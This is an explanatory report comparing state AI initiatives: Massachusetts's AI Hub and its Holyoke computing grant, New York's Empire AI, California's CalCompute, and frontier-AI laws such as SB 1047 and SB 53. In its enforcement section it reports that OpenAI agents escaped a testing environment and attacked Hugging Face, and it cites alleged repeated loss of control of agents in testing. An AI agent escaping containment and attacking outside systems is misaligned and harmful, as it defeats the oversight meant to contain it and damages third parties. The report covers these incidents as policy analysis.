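# The Massachusetts AI Hub compared with other US state AI initiatives

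## The Massachusetts AI Hub: what it is and what it has funded

The Massachusetts AI Hub, which Governor Maura Healey launched in December 2024, is a state spending program to promote artificial intelligence (AI). States can promote AI by, for instance, buying computers for researchers or paying for training. New York's Empire AI consortium and California's planned CalCompute cluster also direct public money toward computing. States can also impose legal duties on those who build or use AI, and California and Colorado have passed laws that bind AI companies.

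The difference matters partly because federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. A federal statute that preempted state AI laws would remove the duties those laws impose on companies, but it would not ordinarily stop a state from spending its own money on computers and grants.

### From executive order to launch

The governor's office planned a hub before any expert group recommended one. On February 14, 2024, Healey signed Executive Order 629, which created the AI Strategic Task Force. According to the Massachusetts Governor's Office in *Governor Healey Signs Executive Order Establishing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Task Force* (2024), the task force had 26 members and a mainly economic task, which was to recommend how the state could help businesses in its leading sectors adopt AI and help startups grow. The members included staff of Amazon, Google and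 Microsoft, university leaders, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO (the state's federation of labor unions), two state legislators and the deputy director of the agency that would later house the Hub. In the same announcement, the office said Healey would ask the legislature for $100 million to create an "Applied AI Hub".

Over nine months, nearly 250 people took part in the task force's 15 working groups. Its final report, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts AI Hub*, acknowledged that members had not agreed unanimously. The task force's central recommendation was to create the Hub, a single body to coordinate computing power, data, research grants, help for startups and training. It wanted the Hub to address weaknesses including the loss of graduates and uneven access to computing, which left startups and smaller colleges struggling. Citing the Massachusetts High Technology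 Council, it reported that about 40% of the state's graduates in AI-related fields stayed, compared with roughly 80% in California, New York and Texas. The task force also proposed a Massachusetts Data Commons, a shared collection of datasets with rules on privacy and ownership. The Hub's grant page, *Accelerating Applied AI in Massachusetts*, lists awards as recent as 2026 but still describes the Data Commons as "forthcoming".

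In November 2024, before the Hub existed, the Massachusetts General Court, the state legislature, passed an economic development law of about $4 billion called the Mass Leads Act (formally *An Act Relative to Strengthening Massachusetts' Economic Leadership*, chapter 238 of the Acts of 2024). The AI money is in line 7002-8070, which totals $103 million. That is slightly more than the $100 million officials usually quote, probably because a clause reserves at least $3 million for a Financial Innovation and Research Center in Worcester. The grants must go toward capital expenses, which generally means lasting assets such as equipment and buildings. The line does not contain the words "AI Hub", and it cites Executive Order 628 as the source of the task force, apparently a mistake for 629.

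The $103 million is a bond authorization, meaning the legislature has permitted the state to borrow up to that amount for a stated purpose. Unlike an appropriation, which grants an agency money to spend, an authorization provides no money by itself. The administration still has to decide how much to borrow and when, and the money is available only until June 30, 2029. On the day of the launch, Pressman (2024) reported in the Boston Globe article *State looks to spend $100 million on race to smarter AI* that officials had started putting $100 million to work, although the law had so far given them only permission to borrow.

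That launch took place on December 19, 2024, at the Museum of Science in Boston. According to the announcement, republished by the technology news site Teknovation.biz, the Hub would be part of the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative (MassTech) and draw on the resources in the Mass Leads Act. MassTech, legally the Massachusetts Technology Park Corporation, is a quasi-public agency, meaning that state law created it to do public work but gave it its own board and some independence from the executive. The founding documents don't explain the choice of MassTech at length, but the budget and the task force's recommendations suggest several reasons. Line 7002-8070 already made MassTech the administrator of the AI grants, and neighboring lines gave it similar programs in robotics, quantum technology and manufacturing. The task force had urged the state to move quickly by using existing institutions,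 and had named MassTech as one of them. It also wanted a public-private partnership, which probably suits an agency with some independence from the governor's cabinet better than a department.

### What the Hub has funded

The table gives the main entries in date order. The sums are state money only.

| Date | Entry | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mass Leads Act, line 7002-8070 | Up to $103 million | Permission to borrow |
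| February 2025 | AI Models Innovation Challenge opens | Up to $2 million | Offer of grants |
| May 2025 | Shared computing resource in Holyoke | $31 million | Grant; first system in use by fall 2026 |
| October 2025 | Challenge, first round, seven projects | $2.88 million | Awards |
| October 2026 | Challenge, second round, five projects | Nearly $3.3 million | Awards |

The February 2025 challenge and the October 2026 awards are part of the same program. The Massachusetts AI Hub lists both years' winners on one page, though it added "Applied" to the program's name for the second round.

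MassTech at first offered up to $2 million for AI models that serve a particular industry. In October 2025, the Massachusetts AI Hub announced that MassTech had awarded $2,882,219 to seven projects, out of 61 submissions from universities and nonprofits. Outside partners committed more than $950,000 in matching funds. EarthDNA received $1 million for three models meant to direct used shoes to reuse, resale and recycling. Boston Children's Hospital received about $200,000 for a system to improve the care of children with Crohn's disease, and one Northeastern University project, on product design, received $16,500.

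For the second round, the Hub sought projects to move existing models from early research into use. Its call for proposals, *Solicitation No. 2026-JAII-05* (2026), capped funding at $1 million per project and added defense and national security to the uses of interest. The Harvard Gazette's *Kempner hosts Mass AI Hub grant award celebration* describes the five winners. At Harvard, Yilun Du's team is developing video-generating models that industrial robots could use to learn tasks without manual programming. Boston University has a language model for monitoring disease outbreaks, and Bristol Community College plans a tool to assess workers' skills against industry frameworks. The Atlantic Resiliency Innovation Institute is working on local flood predictions for energy infrastructure. The fifth grant went to UMass Lowell's applied research arm for a sensor and robotics platform with counter-drone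 uses.

The computing grant and the two rounds of awards come to about $37 million, or 36% of the authorization, and more than four-fifths of that is for computing. This total is based on announcements, so the state may not yet have paid all of it, and some could come from sources other than the Mass Leads Act. The familiar figure of $100 million is the amount the state may borrow, nearly three times what it has announced. About $66 million of the authorization remains unaccounted for, including the $3 million for Worcester. That is not necessarily a sign of trouble, since the program is two years old, its deadline is 2029, and the plans for Holyoke call for further purchases.

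### The computing resource in Holyoke

The Hub's largest project is the Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources, or AICR. Compute is the processing power, chiefly from specialized chips, needed to train and run AI models. The machines are in the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center (MGHPCC), a nonprofit data center in Holyoke that opened in 2012. Brown University's *Brown joins collaborative computing center to meet growing data demands, expand research* (2026) lists the center's members as Boston University, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts and Yale. Brown agreed in December 2026 to move its research computing there over about five years.

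On May 7, 2025, Healey announced the state's $31 million grant and the hiring of the Hub's first director, Sabrina Mansur (MGHPCC, *Governor Healey Advances State's AI Leadership with Major Investments*, 2025). The Massachusetts AI Hub also publicized an estimate that the state and the universities would together invest $120 million over five years. By December 2025, MassTech expected the total to exceed $120 million by 2030 and reported that the six universities would match the state's initial grant. If they match it dollar for dollar, the first phase comes to about $62 million. The other half of the $120 million would then be planned investment, with no public breakdown between the state and the universities.

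The state's role is to provide funding. MGHPCC ran the tender for the equipment, oversaw the installation and says it operates the resource in partnership with its members and the state. This suggests that the nonprofit or its members own the machines, although the announcements do not cover legal title. The member universities pay to run the data center as a whole. Holyoke's municipal utility supplies AICR's electricity from its hydroelectric plant.

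The best source for AICR's size is *Above the Fold*, the newsletter of MIT ORCD, the office that manages research computing at MIT. It lists 248 Nvidia B200 chips, 152 less powerful RTX 6000 Pro chips and 15 pebibytes of working storage (about 17 million gigabytes). By comparison, MIT ORCD was aiming in early 2026 for about 100 B200s open to general use on MIT's own cluster. AICR is therefore large by the standards of a single university's shared equipment, and MassTech described it as one of the largest systems to come out of a state AI program.

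According to the Hub's page *Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources*, at least 40% of computing time will go to startups, entrepreneurs and partner institutions, including nonprofits and colleges outside the consortium. That leaves up to 60% for the six member universities, whose researchers apply through their own institutions. Harvard FAS Research Computing, for example, directs Harvard users to the university's central research computing office. Everyone else can register interest through a form on the Hub's page.

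The system is running, about a year behind its first schedule. *AI Compute Resource Infrastructure RFP Announced* (2025), MGHPCC's call for bids from March 2025, lists three successive systems, with early operation planned for August 2025, January 2027 and August 2028. The vendors for the first were not made public until December 2025. In January 2026 MIT ORCD said the equipment was in the final stages of deployment, and warned of months of delay on ordinary parts across the computing market. MGHPCC introduced the resource on its blog on September 29, 2026, and on November 10 it profiled an "early adopter", the MIT neuroscientist Josh McDermott, who studies how people listen. The profile is good evidence of use by a member university, but it tells us little about the 40% for outsiders, the part of the arrangement that most distinguishes AICR from a university purchase with a state subsidy.

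Later systems will need more capacity, and MGHPCC is adding three megawatts of power and cooling. However, the same blog reported in September 2026 that Holyoke had banned new data centers, though the city still viewed its existing one favorably.

### Training and adoption

The task force wanted the Hub to help train workers and to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI through workshops, technical advice and subsidized trials. This work is harder to assess than the Hub's grants because few of the announcements include a dollar amount for it. Funding is also an obstacle, because line 7002-8070 pays for capital expenses and it is not clear that a training course counts as one.

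Besides the innovation challenge and AICR, the Hub's website lists three programs: Sector Spark, Future Ready and a Summer Career Academy in AI. In May 2025 the Hub was also exploring a startup accelerator with IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. The governor's administration also has AI efforts outside the Hub. At the launch event it announced a partnership with UMass Amherst to place students full-time in state agencies on AI projects. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Executive Office of Education reported on paid virtual internships for 400 public high school students (*Healey-Driscoll Administration Celebrates $500,000 Public-Private Investment to Expand Paid AI Internships*, 2026).

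Two AI adoption measures from 2026, a training offer from Google and a ChatGPT assistant for state workers, are not named in the Hub's list of programs. The assistant is probably not a Hub project, since AI projects inside state government predate the Hub and have had other managers. In January 2024, for example, the state's finance and technology offices began a pilot in which Northeastern students built AI tools for agency staff, including one to help call-center workers at MassHealth, the state's public health insurance program, navigate policy documents. The Google offer is closer to the Hub's mission of preparing the workforce, and the Hub may well be involved in it.

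### What "responsible" means

The word "responsible" appears in nearly every announcement about the Hub. The fullest definition is in the task force's report, where responsible and ethical AI means "prioritizing transparency, fairness, and accountability in all AI applications". Under this definition, AI systems should respect individual rights, avoid bias and promote trust. The report includes no test for whether a system meets this standard and names no one to carry one out. It also lists three other principles: inclusivity and equity, collaboration, and environmental sustainability.

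In practice, the Hub can apply these principles only to those who want something from it. MassTech judged the first round of challenge proposals partly on their ethical and responsible AI practices, though it did not explain in its announcement how it weighed them. The task force also envisioned the Hub enforcing data owners' conditions on the use of their data in the Data Commons, but that power would cover only participants in a service the Hub has yet to open. The state's standards for the AI products it buys also bind vendors, but the task force credited those standards to the executive branch.

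The Hub is not a regulator. It describes itself as a center of AI "innovation and governance" and, in a passage that MGHPCC quotes, as a "neutral convener and catalyst". The February 2024 order, as the governor's office described it, set up a group to study and advise. Line 7002-8070 authorizes grants, and the task force's report gives the Hub the job of coordinating and supporting AI work. None of these documents empowers the Hub to write rules for AI companies, inspect their models or fine them. A company that takes no grant and uses none of the Hub's computing or data has no obligations to it. The task force left binding rules to lawmakers and asked them to balance protecting residents against innovation and economic growth.

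## Public computing for research: New York's Empire AI and California's CalCompute

New York's Empire AI and California's CalCompute, like the Massachusetts machines in Holyoke, address the problem that university researchers cannot afford the computing power that AI companies have. Russell Wald, the executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-resourced universities typically have access to only a few hundred advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The largest technology companies have hundreds of thousands of them.

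The shortage limits what outsiders can study. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may hold back findings that could expose them to regulation or liability. Commercial frontier models are also closed to some extent, so outside researchers can't freely experiment on their inner workings. EleutherAI built its own models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving bioweapon instructions. It relies on grants and donated cloud services, and public computing could let more groups do such work.

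### Empire AI

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in her State of the State address in January 2024. According to Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024), New York was to invest $400 million in a consortium that would run an AI computing center upstate. The seven founding members were the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester joined in 2025, bringing the total to ten.

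Funding has also grown. Nealon (2025), in *Empire AI, housed at UB, awarded $40 million, Gov. Hochul says*, put the total at more than $500 million in public and private funding, including up to $340 million in state capital. Lawmakers had approved $90 million in additional funding a month earlier. Beyond the state capital, at least $160 million comes mostly from the member institutions and philanthropy, but the announcements do not show how much came from each. Like the Massachusetts bond authorization, the $340 million is a ceiling and may be more than the state has paid out so far.

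The consortium is building its computing center in three stages. The first, Alpha, began operating at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus, in October 2024 with 96 GPUs. Although Empire AI is known as a state investment, a private gift from the Simons Foundation paid for Alpha. According to Empire AI's *Who We Are*, Alpha has supported more than 130 projects and hundreds of researchers, in fields from neuroscience to climate science.

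Beta, the second stage, is a $40 million state-funded system. Hochul announced the funding in June 2025 and included Beta's launch in her 2026 agenda. On August 5, 2026, the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) reported that the whole system was available to researchers. Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models, 40 times its capacity for inference (running a trained model), and eight times its storage. Empire AI lists 288 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) of storage. Hochul calls Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country, but her office did not cite a ranking or measure for this.

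Gamma, the permanent center, is under construction on the University at Buffalo's North Campus. When Empire AI announced the launch of Beta, after the 2025 budget, it said the permanent center was on schedule for 2026, but completion is now expected at the end of 2027. Gamma will feed its waste heat into a network that warms campus buildings. The announcements do not include a chip count or a price. Since Beta cost $40 million and a donor paid for Alpha, most of the state's capital is probably meant for Gamma.

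Researchers at the member institutions get time on the machines. The 2025 funding widened access for researchers at SUNY's Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook campuses. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it came fully online, over twice the number that Alpha had supported in almost two years. Demand is clearly strong, but the number of projects is a poor guide to waiting times, because one project may need a few chips for a day and another most of the system for weeks. Empire AI does not explain in its description of itself how it ranks projects or divides time among its members.

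Hochul's office also presents Empire AI as the model for a new federal program, the National Science Foundation's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The two do share the idea of pooling public, university and private money.

### The testing center at Binghamton

On November 10, 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, another SUNY campus. The center will test frontier AI systems independently, carry out research and train AI safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will ask, among other things, whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can compromise privacy or produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). More than 80 scientists are to take part (Fingerlakes1.com,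 *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026), and the center will use Empire AI's computing power (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Hochul launched it about two months before the start date of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

Hochul's office had already announced the center's launch in January, in *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), along with a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state. On its page *AI Responsibility and Research*, Binghamton University more modestly calls the center "one of the nation's first" devoted to ethical AI research.

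The center seems to be independent mainly of AI companies, since its announced funding comes from the state and from donors. Tom Secunda, the Binghamton graduate who led those donors, also chairs Empire AI's board, so the center has close ties to its supplier of computing. Access to models may be the harder problem, and more GPUs would not solve it. Researchers can test a publicly sold model without special permission, but they would normally need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release or to study its internal workings.

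### CalCompute

CalCompute is a planned public cloud, a cluster of computers that approved users would access over the internet. It first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill known mainly for the safety requirements it would have placed on AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) argued that the computing proposal deserved continued attention because it would reduce large technology companies' control of essential infrastructure. The legislature revived the proposal in SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

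Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, SB 53 would have a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency design a computer, but it does not order anyone to build one. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. The agency's secretary would appoint a majority of eight, with four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three representatives of labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose three from public-interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

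The law leaves most of the design to these members, but it requires the platform to be "fully owned and hosted" and to have staff to operate it and to train and support its users. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. By January 1, 2027, the agency must send the legislature the consortium's report, which has to cover the computing already available in California, the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of funding. The report must also assess the state's technology workforce, describe any proposed deals with companies, and recommend how to govern the platform, who should get time on it and how it could draw on public-sector workers. The consortium then dissolves, and lawmakers would still have to decide whether to pay for the machines.

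Under its final clause, the whole section, including the deadline, becomes operative "only upon an appropriation" for its purposes. On a plain reading, there is no consortium to appoint and nobody has to file a report until lawmakers provide money. Marketplace was therefore premature in October 2025 when it described California as having launched an initiative to look into building a cluster.

CalCompute does not appear to have received funding. In April 2026 a state senate subcommittee considered a budget request to carry out SB 53, but the request was for a manager at the Department of Technology to handle duties under the law other than CalCompute, such as reviewing its definition of a frontier model (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda*, 2026). None of the agenda's items for the Government Operations Agency was for CalCompute.

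The adopted budget also appears to include no money for CalCompute. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), published in August, lists items as small as $0.2 million, for a program at UCLA, but has no line for CalCompute under either the Government Operations Agency or the University of California. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the list covers only discretionary spending from the General Fund, the state's main account. Lawmakers also passed AB 113, which amends items throughout the budget (LegiScan's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026)), so a small sum for CalCompute could be elsewhere.

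The consortium also showed no sign of activity. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group that wants the project funded, reported that nobody had been appointed to the consortium and was still inviting people to apply for its nominations. In August the state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed a due date for the CalCompute framework but no filing date, which means little by itself because the report was not yet due. However, a consortium with no members in May and no visible funding in August is very unlikely to deliver a seven-part study by January 1.

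California's campuses are sharing computing resources without CalCompute. In the CENIC AIR network, colleges buy and house their own equipment, and the nonprofit network operator CENIC and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) run it for them. The network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026, according to SDSC (2026). inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported that the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal.

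### How the three compare

| | Massachusetts: Holyoke | New York: Empire AI | California: CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nonprofit data center runs it; legal owner not announced | Consortium buys the machines; University at Buffalo houses them | "Fully owned and hosted", within the University of California if possible |
| Money | $31 million state grant, plus a university match | More than $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital | No known appropriation |
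| Machines running | 248 B200 chips and 152 less powerful ones | 288 Blackwell chips in Beta | None |
| Eligible users | Six universities; at least 40% of time for startups, nonprofits and other colleges | Researchers at ten member institutions | For the consortium to recommend |

Chip counts are the most useful figures to compare. Holyoke's 248 B200s and Beta's 288 processors belong to the same Nvidia generation, so comparing their numbers gives a fair first approximation, excluding Holyoke's 152 weaker chips. On this measure, Massachusetts has about 86% as many top-end chips as New York has in Beta. CENIC AIR has more than either, with 1,044 chips, but they are spread over many campuses, and training a large model requires chips that can exchange data very quickly. Beta's 11-fold gain doesn't help with this comparison because it is measured against Alpha.

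The headline budgets are much less comparable. New York's $500 million includes private money and a permanent building. The $120 million expected in Holyoke includes investment still to come, and the $103 million in the Massachusetts bond authorization also covers grants. The $40 million for Beta and the $31 million state grant for Holyoke are a closer match, but even they do not give a reliable price per chip, since the universities' match may have paid for part of Holyoke's first system.

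The two working programs, in New York and Massachusetts, differ most in who can use them. Empire AI is open to far more of its state's university researchers than any single campus cluster could be, but its members are all universities and research institutions. Massachusetts has promised a large share of computing time to startups and other outside users.

Neither program comes close to industry's computing capacity. Wald used a "few hundred" GPUs to describe what one well-equipped university might have, whereas Beta's 288 serve ten institutions. A company with 200,000 GPUs would have about 700 for every one in Beta. Empire AI therefore exaggerates when it says Beta provides power "typically available only to the largest technology companies". The more realistic benefit is to researchers whose own universities have little equipment, and to teams that need a large part of a cluster for a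 short time.

### Owning hardware that ages

The case for public ownership rests partly on price. California's community colleges say their proposed network would cost a "fraction" of what commercial services charge, though they have an interest in that estimate because it comes from their own funding request. Some technology leaders told CalMatters that in-house systems would also avoid data security risks. Biderman argues that researchers who study powerful companies should not have to rely on those companies for funding or assistance. Public ownership would not remove that dependence entirely, because Empire AI and Holyoke both buy their chips from Nvidia.

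The main objection is that the machines lose value quickly. Beta came less than two years after Alpha opened. It has three times as many GPUs but 11 times the training capacity, which suggests that most of the improvement came from newer technology. Alpha still works, but a researcher who depends on it falls further behind each year. Delays make this worse, because a state that orders chips and then waits for a building or parts loses some of the time when the chips are most useful.

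The hourly cost of owning GPUs depends heavily on how long they last. Beta's $40 million comes to about $139,000 per GPU, including storage and other equipment. If every chip ran constantly for five years, the purchase would cost roughly $3.20 per GPU-hour, before electricity, staff and repairs. Over three years it would cost about $5.30, and if the chips sat idle half the time, both figures would double. Owning is therefore most attractive when demand is steady. A queue of more than 300 projects suggests that New York can keep its machines busy, but a state with uncertain demand might do better to rent.

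States can also combine buying and renting. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works with the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told Marketplace that the country needs new public infrastructure and will probably have to subsidize commercial providers as well. Renting would let researchers move to newer chips sooner, but the state would have to fund it every year and would own nothing. CalCompute must be "fully owned and hosted," which seems to rule out relying only on rented systems. New York and Massachusetts have reduced the risk of being stuck with old chips by buying in stages, so each new system can use newer chips while the building, power supply and cooling stay in use longer. Massachusetts also has a reason to buy because its AI grants must go toward capital expenses, a category that fits a computer much better than a monthly cloud bill.

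## Laws that bind AI companies: California and Colorado

California's SB 53 covers the few developers that train frontier models and addresses catastrophic risks. Colorado's law mainly concerns deployers, the much larger group of businesses and agencies that use AI to make consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical treatment. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called SB 53 the first of its kind because it put duties on companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead of on the businesses that use their tools.

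### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned, or further trained, version also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million.

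The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol with a testing procedure, and build in the capability for a "full shutdown". A shutdown would have stopped the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could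 not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care, so developers would not have been liable for every harm their models caused. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10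 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), his main objection was that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk environment. He also argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. StateScoop attributes the veto to fears of driving away talent and investment, and Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* quotes OpenAI's Jason Kwon predicting that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, eight of California's members of Congress had also written to Newsom, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

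Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. Newsom's test is also hard to apply in practice, because a general-purpose model can end up in almost any setting and its developer cannot know all of them when training starts. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it in advance.

### What SB 53 requires

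After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener then used a second bill, SB 53, to put their recommendations into law. It passed the Assembly 57–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom signed it, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law has two tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and one that also has over $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't prescribe safety standards for the framework, but the company must follow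 what it has published. It must also publish a transparency report on its risk assessments with each new model. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or injury
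- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The law also covers some dangerous deception by a model, but only when it happens outside an evaluation. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the firm Goodwin (2025), the report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model.

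The law protects employees from retaliation if they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for these warnings. Employees whose rights are violated can sue and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. McGuireWoods (2025) summarizes the law section by section.

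| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must reflect a duty of reasonable care | Company chooses the content, then must follow it |
| Risky models | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
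| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, set the maximum penalty at $10 million and protected contractors who reported problems. It also set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic supported the final bill and OpenAI did not endorse it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. They objected, among other things, that the revenue threshold would miss powerful models from small firms, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's own experts had warned against such thresholds. The objection is fair, but a small firm above the computing threshold is exempt only from the framework requirement and still has to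 report incidents and publish the shorter transparency report.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own frameworks, since vague commitments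 are harder to enforce.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

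Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he has a good case. Reportable incidents under the bill included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, even if nobody was hurt. However, the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and the model had to be large enough for the bill to apply, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack wasn't covered. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks mandatory audits could have helped. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter, do not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

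On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The lead claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. In the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company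 over a challenge every major lab has identified.

California has meanwhile started to revive parts of SB 1047. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, so far only proposals, include mandatory independent testing, standards set by the state, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

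### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, as SB 53 does, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds the annual independent audit that California dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker has signed it, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

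### Colorado's first AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A simple program that screened job applications could qualify, even if training it took little computing power. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability.

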